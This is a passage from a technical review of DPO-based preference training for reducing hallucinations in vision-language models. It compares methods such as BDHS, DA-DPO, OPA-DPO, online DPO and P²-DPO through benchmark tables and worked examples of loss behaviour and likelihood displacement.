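| BDHS, masking, during training | 88.83 | 2.99 | 85.03 | 43.12 | 74.09 |
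| GPT-4V's errors and BDHS during training | 88.38 | 2.81 | 84.01 | 45.46 | 74.00 |

Amirloo and colleagues call BDHS competitive with much larger datasets, which is true for POPE, open questions and coverage. On MMHal-Bench-V, the hallucination measure they trust most, the basic version does no better than an untrained model. Only the version that creates negatives during training does better, scoring about the same as training on GPT-4V's errors. The pattern was the same when they used BDHS on VLFeedback answers. Coverage rose from 70.13 with GPT-4's errors to 72.43 with BDHS, while the MMHal-Bench-V score fell from 3.01 to 2.87. The model describes more, and more of what it describes is real, but its answers to individual questions don't become more reliable.

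Tests of the separate steps suggest that keeping the negatives close to the good answer helps most. The MMHal-Bench-V score was 2.25 when the model wrote its negatives from scratch with 98% of the visual tokens hidden, and 2.68 when it completed the sentences of the good answer instead. Hiding every visual token gave 2.80, slightly better than hiding 99%, so the model may not need to see any of the image when it writes negatives.

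### Does the preferred answer matter more?

*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025) finds that in text-only models the quality of the preferred answers largely determines the result, and the rejected answers matter much less. This suggests working on the preferred answers, whereas if GPT-4V's answers are no better in that role than a weak model's, it would seem natural to work on the rejected ones.

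Part of their argument is mathematical. For a prompt q, let p_w(y | q) be the probability that answer y appears as a preferred answer in the dataset, and p_l(y | q) the probability that it appears as a rejected one. If the two answers in a pair are independent of each other, the model that minimises the DPO loss is

p(y | q) ∝ [ p_w(y | q) / p_l(y | q) ]^(1/β) · p_ref(y | q)

When the rejected answers come from the reference model, p_l equals p_ref. If β is also 1, the two cancel, leaving p = p_w, and the trained model reproduces the distribution of preferred answers. Pan and colleagues also show that when the preferred answers stay fixed and the model keeps writing new rejected ones, DPO with a small β comes close to supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers. In neither case should we expect the model to become much better than the answers it imitates.

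The tests used an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. A reward model ranked five answers to each prompt from "worst" to "best". When the worst answer was always rejected, raising the preferred answer from "low" to "best" increased the win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a test of conversational quality, from 25.8% to 36.5%. When the best answer was always preferred, the win rate stayed between 33.6% and 36.5%, whichever answer was rejected. In another test, widening the quality gap between preferred and rejected answers while keeping the preferred answers the same added no more than 1.4 points.

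The results on TruthfulQA, which measures whether a model answers questions truthfully, are less one-sided. With prompts from the larger dataset, UltraFeedback, changing the preferred answer moved the score by 6.1 points and changing the rejected one moved it by 3.6. With the smaller Open Assistant 2, the same changes moved it by 1.3 and 1.7 points. The preferred answer most clearly outweighs the rejected one on conversational quality, but truthfulness is closer to what matters for images.

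In any case, the two studies varied different things.

Amirloo and colleagues changed which model wrote the preferred answer but chose highly ranked answers from both sources, whereas Pan and colleagues changed the quality of the preferred answer. A weak model's best answers may be nearly as accurate as a strong model's, especially on simple questions about a picture. If so, the finding about LLaVA-1.5 doesn't show that the quality of preferred answers is unimportant.

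The pairs also have a different structure. When GPT-4 makes the rejected answer by editing the preferred one, the two aren't independent, so Pan and colleagues' formula doesn't apply directly. The two answers have almost the same style, vocabulary and level of detail, so these largely cancel out in the margin and leave the contrast between a true detail and a false one, whether GPT-4V or LLaVA wrote the rest. In Pan and colleagues' pairs, two separate answers differ in everything that makes one better, so a better preferred answer gives the model more to imitate.

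This would explain why the source of the preferred answer hardly mattered in the edited pairs, while replacing VLFeedback's rejected answers had a large effect. It remains a hypothesis. A direct test would keep GPT-4's edits, add known errors to some of the preferred answers, and measure how much the errors shared by both answers worsen DPO's results.

The studies differ in emphasis on the narrower point of rejected answers. The BDHS experiments kept every preferred answer the same, and the MMHal-Bench-V score still ranged from 2.48 to 2.99. Pan and colleagues, though, measured rejected answers by their overall quality, and two equally bad answers can affect training differently. One might get the colour of a car wrong, and the other might say that the photograph is too blurry to describe. For visual faithfulness, the kind of error seems to matter more than how bad the answer is overall.

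### How much of the difference is useful

Huang and Goyal (2025), in *DCRM*, turn this idea into a number for text models. Their distance-calibrated reward margin (DCRM) divides the useful difference between two answers by the total difference:

DCRM = ( σ(r) − 0.5 ) / ( e + d + 1 )

Here r is a reward model's score for the preferred answer minus its score for the rejected one. The edit distance e is the number of tokens that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one answer into the other, and d is the absolute difference between the two answers' log-probabilities under the reference model.

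Two pairs can have the same reward-model improvement, r = 1, and therefore the same numerator, 0.231, but very different DCRM values. In the first pair, the answers differ only in the colour of a kettle, with e = 1 and d = 1, and DCRM is 0.077. In the second, the rejected answer gets the colour wrong and is also written in another style, with e = 40 and d = 9, and DCRM is 0.0046, about one-seventeenth of the first.

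Across the models that Huang and Goyal trained, a dataset's average DCRM had a correlation of 0.59 with the improvement on AlpacaEval, compared with 0.43 for the reward difference alone. They then used DCRM to choose pairs from existing pools of answers. For Llama-3.2-1B, with answers from two other models, this raised the win rate from 20.0% to 24.5%. For Llama-2-7B, with its own answers, it made almost no difference, probably because those answers were already similar.

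Choosing pairs by similarity alone isn't enough. When Huang and Goyal left the reward difference out of the formula and picked the most similar answers, Llama-2-7B's win rate was only 14.8%, compared with 22.4% for the full formula and 12.6% before training. Very similar answers often have no difference worth learning, like the paraphrases that BDHS tries to filter out.

Another of their experiments shows that a strong source doesn't guarantee a good preferred answer. They paired answers from Gemma-2-9B, the stronger model, with answers from Mistral-7B. When a reward model labelled the preferred answer in each pair, Gemma's was preferred about 70% of the time, and Llama-3.2-1B trained on these pairs reached a win rate of 20.0%. When Gemma's answer was always preferred, the win rate fell to 10.3%, below the 14.2% before training, although only some of the labels had changed and the texts were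 the same. Gemma's answers had a recognisable style, including more emojis, and the trained model reproduced it.

DCRM should favour RLHF-V and POVID over VLFeedback, because their corrections and edits leave most of each answer unchanged. But it depends on a reward model that scores the better answer higher. For images, that model would have to distinguish true statements about the picture from false ones, and the reward models trained on POVID and RLHF-V apparently detected edited text instead.

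### Pairs that are too easy

A small difference between two answers can be obvious or hard to detect. Qiu, Ning and colleagues (2026) argue in *DA-DPO* that vision-language models learn too much from the obvious pairs and too little from the subtle ones. On pairs held out of training, the implicit reward rose more for the easiest quarter than for the hardest. They call this overfitting, but by itself it shows only that the model learns easy pairs faster. The loss of general ability in some of their DPO runs is better evidence of a problem.

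Their method estimates each pair's difficulty in two ways. CLIP measures how much better the preferred answer matches the image than the rejected one, and LLaVA-1.5-7B measures how much more probable it finds the preferred answer. Large gaps mean an easy pair. The method converts both gaps to a scale from 0 to 1, averages them with a weight for how often each model ranks the training pairs correctly, and adds 1. The result, b, is between 1 for the hardest pairs and 2 for the easiest. If u is the ordinary DPO margin, the new loss is

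L = −log σ( b · u )

Qiu and colleagues describe this as giving less weight to easy pairs, but at the start it gives them more. Each pair's training weight is now b · σ(−b · u). When u is zero, this is 1 for the easiest pairs and 0.5 for the hardest. An easy pair counts for less than a hard one with the same margin only when u passes 0.88. At u = 2, the weights are 0.04 for the easiest pairs and 0.12 for the hardest. The model thus learns easy pairs quickly, after which they have little effect on training.

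Training on the BPO dataset used 180,000 pairs, whose negatives came partly from weakening the image and partly from errors added by a language model. In the table, the AMBER and Object HalBench columns give the percentage of responses with a hallucination, and the GQA column gives accuracy on questions that require reasoning about an image.

| Model and training | AMBER | AMBER coverage | Object HalBench | GQA |
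|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 36.4 | 51.0 | 54.7 | 62.0 |
| with DPO | 35.7 | 58.4 | 43.3 | 45.3 |
| with DA-DPO | 28.0 | 57.4 | 39.7 | 59.8 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 33.9 | 52.4 | 56.3 | 63.0 |
| with DPO | 45.7 | 61.9 | 39.0 | 60.9 |
| with DA-DPO | 32.2 | 59.0 | 37.0 | 61.5 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 70.4 | 74.8 | 41.3 | 59.6 |
| with DPO | 59.0 | 66.5 | 34.3 | 55.0 |
| with DA-DPO | 51.8 | 64.1 | 28.0 | 59.2 |

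DA-DPO produces fewer responses with hallucinations than ordinary DPO for all three models. Its coverage is also one to three points lower each time, so some of the gain probably comes from responses that mention less. The large recovery on GQA for the 7B model needs some caution, because its DPO baseline is a model that BPO's makers released. In the 13B comparison, ordinary DPO lowered the GQA score by only about two points.

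DA-DPO also outperforms ordinary DPO on preference data other than BPO. When trained on 10,000 pairs from VLFeedback, LLaVA-1.5-7B hallucinated in 34.5% of its AMBER responses with ordinary DPO and 29.7% with DA-DPO. On MMHal-Bench, the rates were 65% and 53%.

Deleting the easy pairs worked less well. When Qiu and colleagues removed the easiest quarter of BPO and used ordinary DPO on the rest, the AMBER rate was 37.8%, slightly worse than with all the pairs. They think filtering discards useful variety along with the uninformative examples.

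The hardest pairs are not always the best to train on. Qiu and colleagues sorted the data by difficulty, once using CLIP's estimate and once using LLaVA's, and trained a separate model on each quarter. On Object HalBench, CLIP's hardest quarter gave the lowest hallucination rate, 41.3%, compared with 52.7% for its easiest. With LLaVA's estimate, the second-hardest quarter did best, at 42.3%, and the hardest scored 46.7%. They suspect that the hardest pairs include some whose rejected answer is actually correct. Checking the answer against the image is the only way to tell such a pair from one with a very subtle error.

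## Corrections the model would be unlikely to write

A preferred answer can be entirely accurate about the image and still teach the model little if the model would almost never have written it. Yang and colleagues based their training method, OPA-DPO, on this idea. They call an answer on-policy if the reference model gives it more than some small probability, and off-policy otherwise. The model's own answers are on-policy, but answers that a person or GPT-4V has written or corrected are often off-policy, and Yang and colleagues argue that DPO can barely learn from these. Their experiments are good evidence for staying close to what the model already writes, but their theoretical claims are stronger than the mathematics supports.

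### Why a correction might have little effect

The objective behind DPO includes a KL penalty, to which each answer contributes p · log(p / p_ref), where p is the answer's probability under the trained model and p_ref is its probability under the reference model. If p stays positive while p_ref approaches zero, this contribution grows without limit, and no finite reward can offset it. Yang and colleagues conclude that a model trained with this objective can never learn a preferred answer whose probability under the reference model is near zero.

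The DPO loss doesn't contain the penalty, so the paper also describes how the limit would show up in training. Every pair starts with a weight of 0.5. Because the preferred answer is so unlikely, a single training step can multiply its probability many times. The margin then jumps and the weight drops towards zero, even though the model is still very unlikely to write the answer.

With β = 0.1, the weight falls to 0.05 once the margin reaches 2.94, a change of 29.4 nats in log-probability. If all of that comes from the preferred answer, the answer becomes about six trillion times as likely. Over 100 tokens, though, that is a factor of only 1.34 per token. A correction whose tokens had a typical probability of 0.3 would end up at 0.4, so the model still wouldn't write it.

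So the effect is real, but "never" is true only in the limit. A language model gives every text a probability above zero, and that probability is tiny for any long answer, even one the model writes itself. A 100-token answer with a typical probability of 0.7 per token has a total probability of about 3 in 10¹⁶. A fixed threshold for whole answers would therefore class many long answers as off-policy just because they are long. The average per token is more informative, and Yang and colleagues use it in their measurements.

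It also matters whether the improbability is concentrated in one word or spread across the whole answer. Suppose two descriptions of a kitchen differ in one word, and the reference model gives "red" a probability of 0.9 and the correct "green" 0.01. Training has to shift the log-odds by log(0.9 / 0.01), or 4.5 nats, before "green" becomes the likelier word. The margin is then 0.45 and the weight is still 0.39. Even if "green" started at one in a million, the weight would be 0.20 when it overtook "red". DPO should therefore be able to learn a single-word correction. The shrinking weight is mainly a problem for answers written entirely by someone else in a different style.

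Two later papers make versions of this argument. In one of them, *P²-DPO*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) reason that the implicit reward of an off-policy preferred answer goes to infinity because its denominator, p_ref, approaches zero. But the trained model starts as a copy of the reference model, so the numerator is just as small and the implicit reward starts at zero.

In *Optimizing LVLMs with On-Policy Data for Effective Hallucination Mitigation*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025) offer a proof that when a training step raises the probability of one token, the most likely false token stays ahead of every other correct token. The proof covers one step of supervised fine-tuning rather than DPO, and it leaves out the token that the step trains. It also doesn't depend on how likely that token was, so it applies equally to on-policy data.

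### Errors added, errors corrected and answers ranked

Yang and colleagues use the distinction to explain why published methods get such different results. POVID and another method, HALVA, add errors to good answers. If the model saw the good answer during supervised fine-tuning, that answer is on-policy. But the errors come from another model, so DPO lowers the probability of mistakes the model may not have been making and leaves its own mistakes largely uncorrected.

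RLHF-V, HA-DPO and HSA-DPO build training pairs by having people or a stronger model correct answers that a model wrote. The rejected answers contain real mistakes, but the preferred answers are often off-policy, meaning that the model being trained would be unlikely to write them.

RLAIF-V avoids both problems by having the model write both answers. A stronger model, LLaVA-NeXT, then judges which has fewer hallucinations. According to Amirloo and colleagues, RLAIF-V splits this judgement into easier sub-tasks, scores each one and combines the scores, which might allow weaker models to act as judges. Yang and colleagues say the method's weakness is that the preferred answer may also contain hallucinations, which they think is why RLAIF-V needs a lot of data and several rounds of training.

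In a retest on AMBER, LLaVA-1.5-7B hallucinated in 34.7% of its responses without preference training, 34.3% with POVID, 35.6% with HA-DPO and 16.2% with RLAIF-V. That fits the theory, but RLAIF-V is the only method in its class, and it also differs from the others in its data and judge. HSA-DPO fits less well, because it uses corrections and yet its published rate for LLaVA-1.5-13B is 13.4%, close to OPA-DPO's 12.8%.

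The figures for POVID also differ between papers. Yu and colleagues list hallucination rates of 28.6% on AMBER and 36.7% on Object HalBench, where Yang and colleagues measured 34.3% and 50.7%. POVID achieves almost nothing by Yang's figures, but by Yu's it removes about a third of the hallucinated responses on Object HalBench.

### Training on the corrections first

OPA-DPO keeps the expert's corrections and changes the model so that they become likely. It has four steps.

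1. The model answers 4,800 prompts about images. Random sampling brings out the errors it tends to make.
2. GPT-4V receives the image, the prompt, the model's answer and a reference answer. It scores each sentence for hallucination and rewrites the false ones with as few changes as possible.
3. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on both the reference answers and the corrected answers. Yang and colleagues call this on-policy alignment, and the result becomes the new reference model.
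4. DPO then trains the model to prefer the reference answer and the corrected answer to the one it originally wrote. The loss also includes an image contrast and an anchor, as in mDPO.

Supervised fine-tuning keeps raising the probability of a token until the model predicts it with high probability, because it has no pair weight that shrinks as the answer becomes more likely than it was at the start. When DPO then begins, all margins are back at zero and the good answers are no longer unlikely under the model.

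Yang and colleagues also trained models with only one of the two stages. The AMBER and Object HalBench columns in the table give the percentage of responses with a hallucination.

| Model and training | AMBER | AMBER coverage | Object HalBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 34.7 | 51.6 | 55.7 |
| alignment step only | 23.2 | 52.8 | 28.0 |
| DPO only | 22.6 | 48.0 | 23.0 |
| both | 11.6 | 47.9 | 13.0 |
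| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 31.8 | 51.9 | 51.0 |
| alignment step only | 21.4 | 54.1 | 31.3 |
| DPO only | 27.5 | 50.4 | 32.7 |
| both | 12.8 | 48.3 | 16.3 |

Adding the alignment step to DPO cuts the hallucination rates roughly in half. The 7B model's coverage does not drop, which makes its result one of the more convincing improvements from any DPO method. The 13B model's coverage drops by about two points.

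DPO without the alignment step still cut the 7B model's hallucination rate on Object HalBench from 55.7% to 23.0%, so the model clearly learned something from pairs with off-policy preferred answers. Part of this improvement may have come from the rejected answers, which the model had written itself and which could become less likely whether or not the corrections became more likely. The alignment step alone, which only imitates good answers, was a strong baseline. On AMBER it did about as well as DPO alone for the 7B model and better for the 13B model, and it raised coverage in both.

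To see whether the corrections themselves had become more likely, Yang and colleagues took 200 answers that GPT-4V had heavily revised and measured their average log-probability per token. It hardly changed after DPO alone, but rose considerably with OPA-DPO. They also measured the average KL divergence per token between different versions of the 7B model:

| Comparison | Divergence |
|---|---|
| Original model to DPO only | 0.039 |
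| Original model to alignment step only | 0.276 |
| Original model to both stages | 0.371 |
| Alignment step to both stages | 0.025 |

They attribute the small movement after DPO alone to the KL constraint, but the lower learning rate is a simpler explanation for at least part of it. Supervised fine-tuning started at 2 × 10⁻⁵ and DPO at 10⁻⁶, a twentieth of that, so DPO would have moved the model less even without the constraint. After the alignment step, DPO moved the model even less (0.025) and still halved the hallucination rate, so the size of the movement is a poor guide to how useful the training was.

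The full method also includes two passes of supervised fine-tuning that the DPO-only version lacks. A fairer test would give both versions the same amount of fine-tuning, one on these corrections and the other on good answers to different prompts. If only the first version improved, that would be strong evidence that familiarity with the corrections causes the improvement.

OPA-DPO has lower hallucination rates than RLAIF-V, which used 16,000 examples, on AMBER (11.6% against 16.2%) and Object HalBench (13.0% against 16.0%). But RLAIF-V covers more of the labelled objects (50.4% against 47.9%) and hallucinates in fewer of its answers on MMHal-Bench (38% against 45%). OPA-DPO's saving in data is also smaller than it seems, because its reference answers come from the RLAIF-V dataset, where they had already been generated and ranked as preferred.

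Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their models have become slightly conservative. In one example, a young man sits on some steps looking at his phone, and the fully trained model describes the steps, the graffiti, his sweatshirt and his backpack but not the phone. On the adversarial set of POPE, the 7B model's precision rose from 89.1% to 95.6% while its accuracy fell from 84.9% to 82.6%. These figures imply that it says "yes" to 68% of the objects labelled as present, down from 80%. Errors in POPE's labels may explain some of that drop, but probably not all.

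The loss weights each sentence by GPT-4V's score, supposedly to concentrate training on the errors, but the published weights do the reverse, giving 2.5 to sentences free of hallucination and 1.0 to totally false ones. This looks like a mistake and may be a misprint, but it matters little either way. When Yang and colleagues removed these weights and a similar set for the image contrast, the 7B model's AMBER rate rose only from 11.6% to 12.6%.

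### New answers during training

An answer can be on-policy when it is collected but become less so as training changes the model. Yu and colleagues therefore count an answer as on-policy only if the current model wrote it, a stricter definition than Yang and colleagues use. Online DPO meets the stricter definition because the model writes new answers throughout training and a judge picks the better one each time.

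Amirloo and colleagues tried this on LLaVA-1.6-7B, with the larger LLaVA-1.6-34B as the judge. Online DPO used only the images and prompts from POVID or RLHF-V, while ordinary, offline DPO also used the datasets' answers. In a mixed version, each training example had an even chance of using the dataset's pair or a new one. A few of the scores differ slightly from those they report elsewhere for the same models.

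| Training | POPE | MMHal-Bench-V | Open questions | MM-Vet | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.41 | 2.71 | 78.96 | 43.94 | 68.13 |
| POVID, offline | 88.09 | 3.07 | 78.63 | 40.60 | 73.48 |
| POVID, online | 86.49 | 2.94 | 82.61 | 43.26 | 68.45 |
| POVID, mixed | 88.03 | 3.10 | 82.75 | 42.80 | 74.53 |
| RLHF-V, offline | 83.86 | 3.26 | 70.58 | 37.16 | 64.26 |
| RLHF-V, online | 85.40 | 3.27 | 79.66 | 41.01 | 68.13 |
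| RLHF-V, mixed | 85.57 | 3.16 | 78.46 | 41.10 | 67.82 |

With RLHF-V's prompts, online training did better in every column. Amirloo and colleagues say that it won on all their benchmarks, which is nearly right, but the original text-only MMHal-Bench score fell from 3.15 to 3.10. The largest differences are in open questions, MM-Vet and coverage. On MMHal-Bench-V the two are practically tied, at 3.26 and 3.27. The human corrections improved faithfulness as much as new answers did, but they did damage elsewhere that online training mostly avoided. The gain in faithfulness suggests that DPO can learn from off-policy corrections.

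With POVID, by contrast, offline training improved both POPE and coverage, while online training left them almost unchanged. Under Yang and colleagues' theory, POVID's preferred answers count as on-policy, but errors invented by GPT-4V should bring little benefit. Amirloo and colleagues plausibly attribute the offline gain to the fact that GPT-4V wrote the errors specifically to create a contrast in faithfulness, whereas two answers written by the model may differ mainly in other ways. Combining offline and online training kept the benefits of both with POVID but brought no further benefit with RLHF-V.

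Some of the advantage of online DPO may come from the judge's knowledge rather than from who wrote the answers. Online training had help at every step from a stronger model, LLaVA-1.6-34B, which picked the preferred answer in 98.6% of held-out POVID pairs and 93.9% of held-out RLHF-V pairs. When the 7B model judged its own answers instead, it still improved overall, but less consistently.

Yu and colleagues tested this more directly by changing the preferred answers and keeping the rejected ones. They first trained a version of Qwen2-VL-7B to classify whole responses as hallucinated or clean. Its training data was 8,400 answers that DeepSeek-V3, a text-only model, had labelled by comparing each one with a reference answer. They then trained LLaVA-1.5-7B with two rounds of DPO. In the first, the preferred answers were reference answers from existing datasets. In the second, LLaVA wrote five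 answers to each prompt. The answer the classifier rated cleanest became the preferred one, and the answer it rated most likely to contain a hallucination became the rejected one.

The table gives the percentage of responses with a hallucination, and every trained model in it used the ordinary DPO loss.

| Preferred answers | Object HalBench | MMHal-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 55.0 | 61 |
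| First round: reference answers | 48.7 | 50 |
| Second round: the model's own | 13.7 | 34 |
| Second round: reference answers | 24.3 | 48 |

Replacing the model's own clean answers with reference answers in the second round made the result clearly worse, by about 13 answers out of 96 on MMHal-Bench. This is the best evidence that on-policy preferred answers work better, because the images, prompts and rejected answers stayed the same.

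However, the swap doesn't quite isolate the effect of probability, because it also changed the style of the preferred answers. A difference in style between the reference and rejected answers gives DPO more textual shortcuts.

The first round is also hard to reconcile with the claim that models can't learn from off-policy answers. Yu and colleagues say they included this round mainly because it makes the model's answers longer. DPO evidently taught the model something about how the reference answers were written, even though hallucinations on Object HalBench fell only a little.

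The full method gives more weight to pairs with a margin near zero, which reduces the two rates further, to 12.3% and 30%. Coverage on AMBER fell from 51.6% to 48.6%. The MMHal-Bench result may also somewhat overstate the improvement, because DeepSeek-V3 labelled the classifier's training data without seeing the images, using the same zero-to-six scale as MMHal-Bench. The classifier may have learned to predict that kind of judge's scores as well as to detect hallucinations.

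### When every answer contains the same error

Ranking can only choose among the answers the model writes. If all of them describe a logo on a cap that has none, the judge can at best prefer the one with fewer other mistakes. The shared error mostly cancels out, so training does little to remove it. If the answers contain different errors, DPO makes the errors in the preferred one more likely.

When a question assumes something false, all of the model's sampled answers are often wrong. LLaVA-1.5-7B rejected the false assumption in only 6.3% of the questions in Khayatan and colleagues' HalluScope benchmark. If five sampled answers each had an independent 6.3% chance of being right, all five would be wrong 72% of the time (0.937⁵). The true share is probably higher, because the model accepts the false assumption every time on some questions and hardly ever on others.

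Yu and colleagues deal with this by dropping every prompt whose five answers are all hallucinated. They also drop prompts whose answers are all clean, since the rejected answer would then be correct. Keeping all the prompts nearly doubled the training set but raised the hallucination rate on Object HalBench from 13.7% to 19.0%. On MMHal-Bench the rate rose from 34% to 65%, which was higher than before any preference training. They didn't remove the two kinds of prompt separately, so it is unclear which did more harm.

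Dropping these prompts protects the model from bad examples, but it also removes the cases where the model most needs correction. Repeating the process can help if the right answer is merely rare. If each answer has a 1% chance of being right, a set of five will include at least one right answer about 5% of the time. If training on other prompts raises the chance per answer to 10%, that figure rises to 41%, and the next round has many more usable pairs. If the model practically never gives the right answer, a person or a stronger model has to supply it, as in the second step of OPA-DPO. Yang and colleagues show examples where only the fully trained model points out that a question has a false premise, while DPO alone generally leaves the absurd answers unchanged.

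Zhang and colleagues' method, P²-DPO, gets better answers from the same model by improving its visual input. It uses the model's attention to find the part of the image that matters for the question. The model writes the preferred answer when it sees the full image together with a crop of that part, and the rejected answer when it sees the image with that part mildly erased.

Another set of pairs is meant to make the model less sensitive to noise. The rejected answer comes from a noisy image, and the preferred answer comes from the clean image using a decoding procedure that favours words whose scores fall when noise is added. DPO trains the model to favour the preferred answer even when it is given only the noisy image.

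Zhang and colleagues consider these pairs on-policy by definition because the model wrote both answers, but the definition they share with Yang and colleagues depends on how probable an answer is given the image used in training. An answer that the model gives only with the help of a crop may be unlikely without it. Such an unlikely answer is useful because it can contain a correction that ordinary sampling would have missed.

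They compared the pairs on implicit preference strength, where a large negative value is supposed to indicate a large gap between the pairs and the model. It averaged −58.5 for RLHF-V, 12.4 for the pairs made with crops and 45.6 for the noise pairs. But their method keeps only pairs whose difference in log-probability falls within a chosen range, which may explain part of the contrast.

On AMBER, P²-DPO reduced the share of LLaVA-1.5-7B's responses containing a hallucination from 36.4% to 26.7%, compared with 34.5% for ordinary DPO on RLHF-V. (A second table gives 29.3% for what should be the same model.) For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the rate fell from 29.0% to 24.9%, while ordinary DPO left it at 29.3%. Zhang and colleagues don't report AMBER's coverage score, so some of these gains could come from the models describing less of each image.

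Their ordinary DPO baseline is also rather weak, lowering LLaVA's hallucination rate on MMHal-Bench only from 62% to 60%. Li and colleagues, who introduced MISP-DPO, got a 13.5-point drop with ordinary DPO on the same model and dataset, though with a different judge. That larger drop is hard to reconcile with the idea that these corrections are too unlikely for DPO to use.

Training on-policy wasn't enough to make P²-DPO work, either. The AMBER rate was 34.7% when Zhang and colleagues left out the crop pairs and 33.6% when they left out the noise pairs. In both cases the model trained only on answers it had written itself, and did about as well as with human corrections from RLHF-V. Leaving out an additional loss that compares the preferred answer's probability with and without the important part of the image also raised the rate, to 33.1%.

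Another limit, which Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, is that the method is meant for cases where the model has already picked up the visual evidence but fails to use it. On questions about text in images where the model's attention was already concentrated on the right place, the method raised accuracy from 66.3% to 70.1%, while with ordinary DPO it was 65.7%. If the model misreads the text even when given the crop, the preferred answer will contain the same mistake as the rejected one.

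## A long description with one wrong detail

DPO gives the model little guidance about which words make an answer false, even when the model could easily have written both answers in the pair. The loss adds up the log-probabilities of all the words in each answer and compares the totals. In a long description with one invented object, the false word contributes a small part of the total.

### What cancels and what remains

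Suppose a photograph shows a woman cutting a cake, with a bag on the floor. The preferred description is "A woman is cutting a cake at a wooden table. A bag lies on the floor." The rejected one is "A woman is cutting a cake at a wooden table. A dog lies on the floor, watching her closely." The table gives invented changes in log-probability, in nats, after some training.

| Part of the description | Preferred | Rejected | Difference |
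|---|---|---|---|
| Everything before "bag" or "dog" | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| "bag" or "dog" | +1.5 | −2.0 | 3.5 |
| "lies on the floor" | +0.1 | −0.4 | 0.5 |
| The ending | 0 | −3.0 | 3.0 |
| Total | +1.1 | −5.9 | 7.0 |

With β at 0.1, the margin is 0.7 and the loss is 0.403. The opening adds nothing to the margin, and its upward and downward pushes on the model's parameters cancel, because each of its words follows the same text in both descriptions. "Lies on the floor" also appears in both, but after different words, so its effects don't cancel completely.

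The model needs the photograph only to choose between "bag" and "dog", and that choice supplies half the margin. Most of the rest comes from the clause about watching, which the model can learn to avoid as a matter of style. In a longer description, if 50 words after the error each shift by only 0.07 nats, together they contribute as much to the margin as the false word.

Length alone can also widen the margin. If the preferred description has 80 tokens and the rejected one has 120, lowering every token's log-probability by 0.05 nats reduces the totals by 4 and 6 nats. The margin grows by 0.2 although the model has learned nothing about the image.

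### When both descriptions become less likely

Now suppose that the preferred description loses 2 nats and the rejected one loses 12. Their implicit rewards are −0.2 and −1.2, so the margin is 1.0 and the DPO loss has fallen from 0.693 to 0.313. But the faithful description is now 7.4 times less likely than before, an effect called likelihood displacement.

The lost probability has to go to other answers. Suppose the whole change happens at one word, where "bag" started at 30%, "dog" at 50% and all other words together at 20%. "Bag" drops to 4% and "dog" to almost nothing, leaving 96% for the others. These might include "rug", which could be true, and "cat", which isn't, but the pair contains no information about either.

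Wang and colleagues reported this effect in vision-language models in 2024 but gave no figures. Several groups had already seen it in text models. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named the effect in *Unintentional Unalignment* and studied which answers gain probability instead. They call the effect benign if those answers are as good as the preferred one, for example because they mean the same thing, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

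To rule out complicated causes, one experiment trained three text models on a single prompt at a time, with one-token answers. Each prompt asked the model whether it agreed with a statement. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, averaged over ten runs, while "Yes" became much more likely. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", probability mostly shifted to other spellings of "yes", which is harmless.

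The model has a vector for each word in its vocabulary, and it scores a word by taking the dot product of that vector with a hidden vector representing the text so far. When the two answers in a pair are single tokens, DPO pushes the hidden vector along the difference between their word vectors.

In a toy vocabulary, "No" is (3, 1), "Never" is (3, −1) and "Yes" is (−3, 2). "No" minus "Never" is (0, 2), because their shared negative meaning cancels. Moving one unit in this direction raises the score of "No" by 2 and lowers that of "Never" by 2, but raises that of "Yes" by 4. If the probabilities of "No", "Never" and "Yes" start at 80%, 10% and 10%, moving two units changes "No" to 13% and "Yes" to 87%.

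For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derived a similarity score called CHES. They sum the model's hidden vectors over each answer, take the dot product of the two sums, and subtract the squared norm of the preferred answer's sum. The score is zero for identical answers and can be strongly negative for unrelated ones. It can be positive when the rejected answer resembles the preferred one but is longer. In their experiments, pairs with high scores contributed most to displacement.

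*DPO-Shift* (2025) also attributes displacement to similar answers and finds that it extends to test prompts. *ACPO* (2026) applies the argument to vision-language models, where preference pairs are often very similar, and warns that training can suppress correct visual words that both answers share. This could happen here because the shared opening cancels in the loss. The loss doesn't reward making the woman or the cake less likely, but it also doesn't penalise a drop caused by updates that target later words.

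A different mechanism can affect ranked datasets, where the same answer may win one comparison and lose another. According to *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), a training step raises an answer's probability only if the answer wins more often than the model's implicit rewards predict. An answer that wins 60% of its comparisons will therefore lose probability if those rewards predict 80%.

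This seems to conflict with the evidence for small edits. Amirloo and colleagues got more faithful answers from pairs that differed in one detail, but Razin and colleagues recommend pairs that are clearly distinct. Both can be right if displacement on images is often harmless because the model only rewords the same facts. To check this, someone would have to track the preferred answer's probability and also sample the answers that replaced it and compare them with the image.

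### Keeping the preferred answer likely

Wang and colleagues added their anchor to mDPO to counter displacement. It is a loss on the preferred answer alone:

L_anchor = −log σ( β log[ p(y_w | m, q) / p_ref(y_w | m, q) ] − δ )

The threshold δ is zero by default, so the loss falls as the answer becomes more likely than it was under the reference model. The next table compares two outcomes that have the same loss under ordinary DPO.

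| Change in log-probability | DPO loss | Anchor loss | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.693 | 0.693 | 1.386 |
| Preferred −2, rejected −12 | 0.313 | 0.798 | 1.111 |
| Preferred +2, rejected −8 | 0.313 | 0.598 | 0.911 |

The anchor improves the last outcome, but the sum still falls when both answers become less likely. Wang and colleagues write that the anchor forces the reward to be positive, which is too strong a claim for a penalty of this size. In the middle row, though, the anchor makes the push that raises the preferred answer about three times as strong as the push that lowers the rejected one, whereas in ordinary DPO they are equal.

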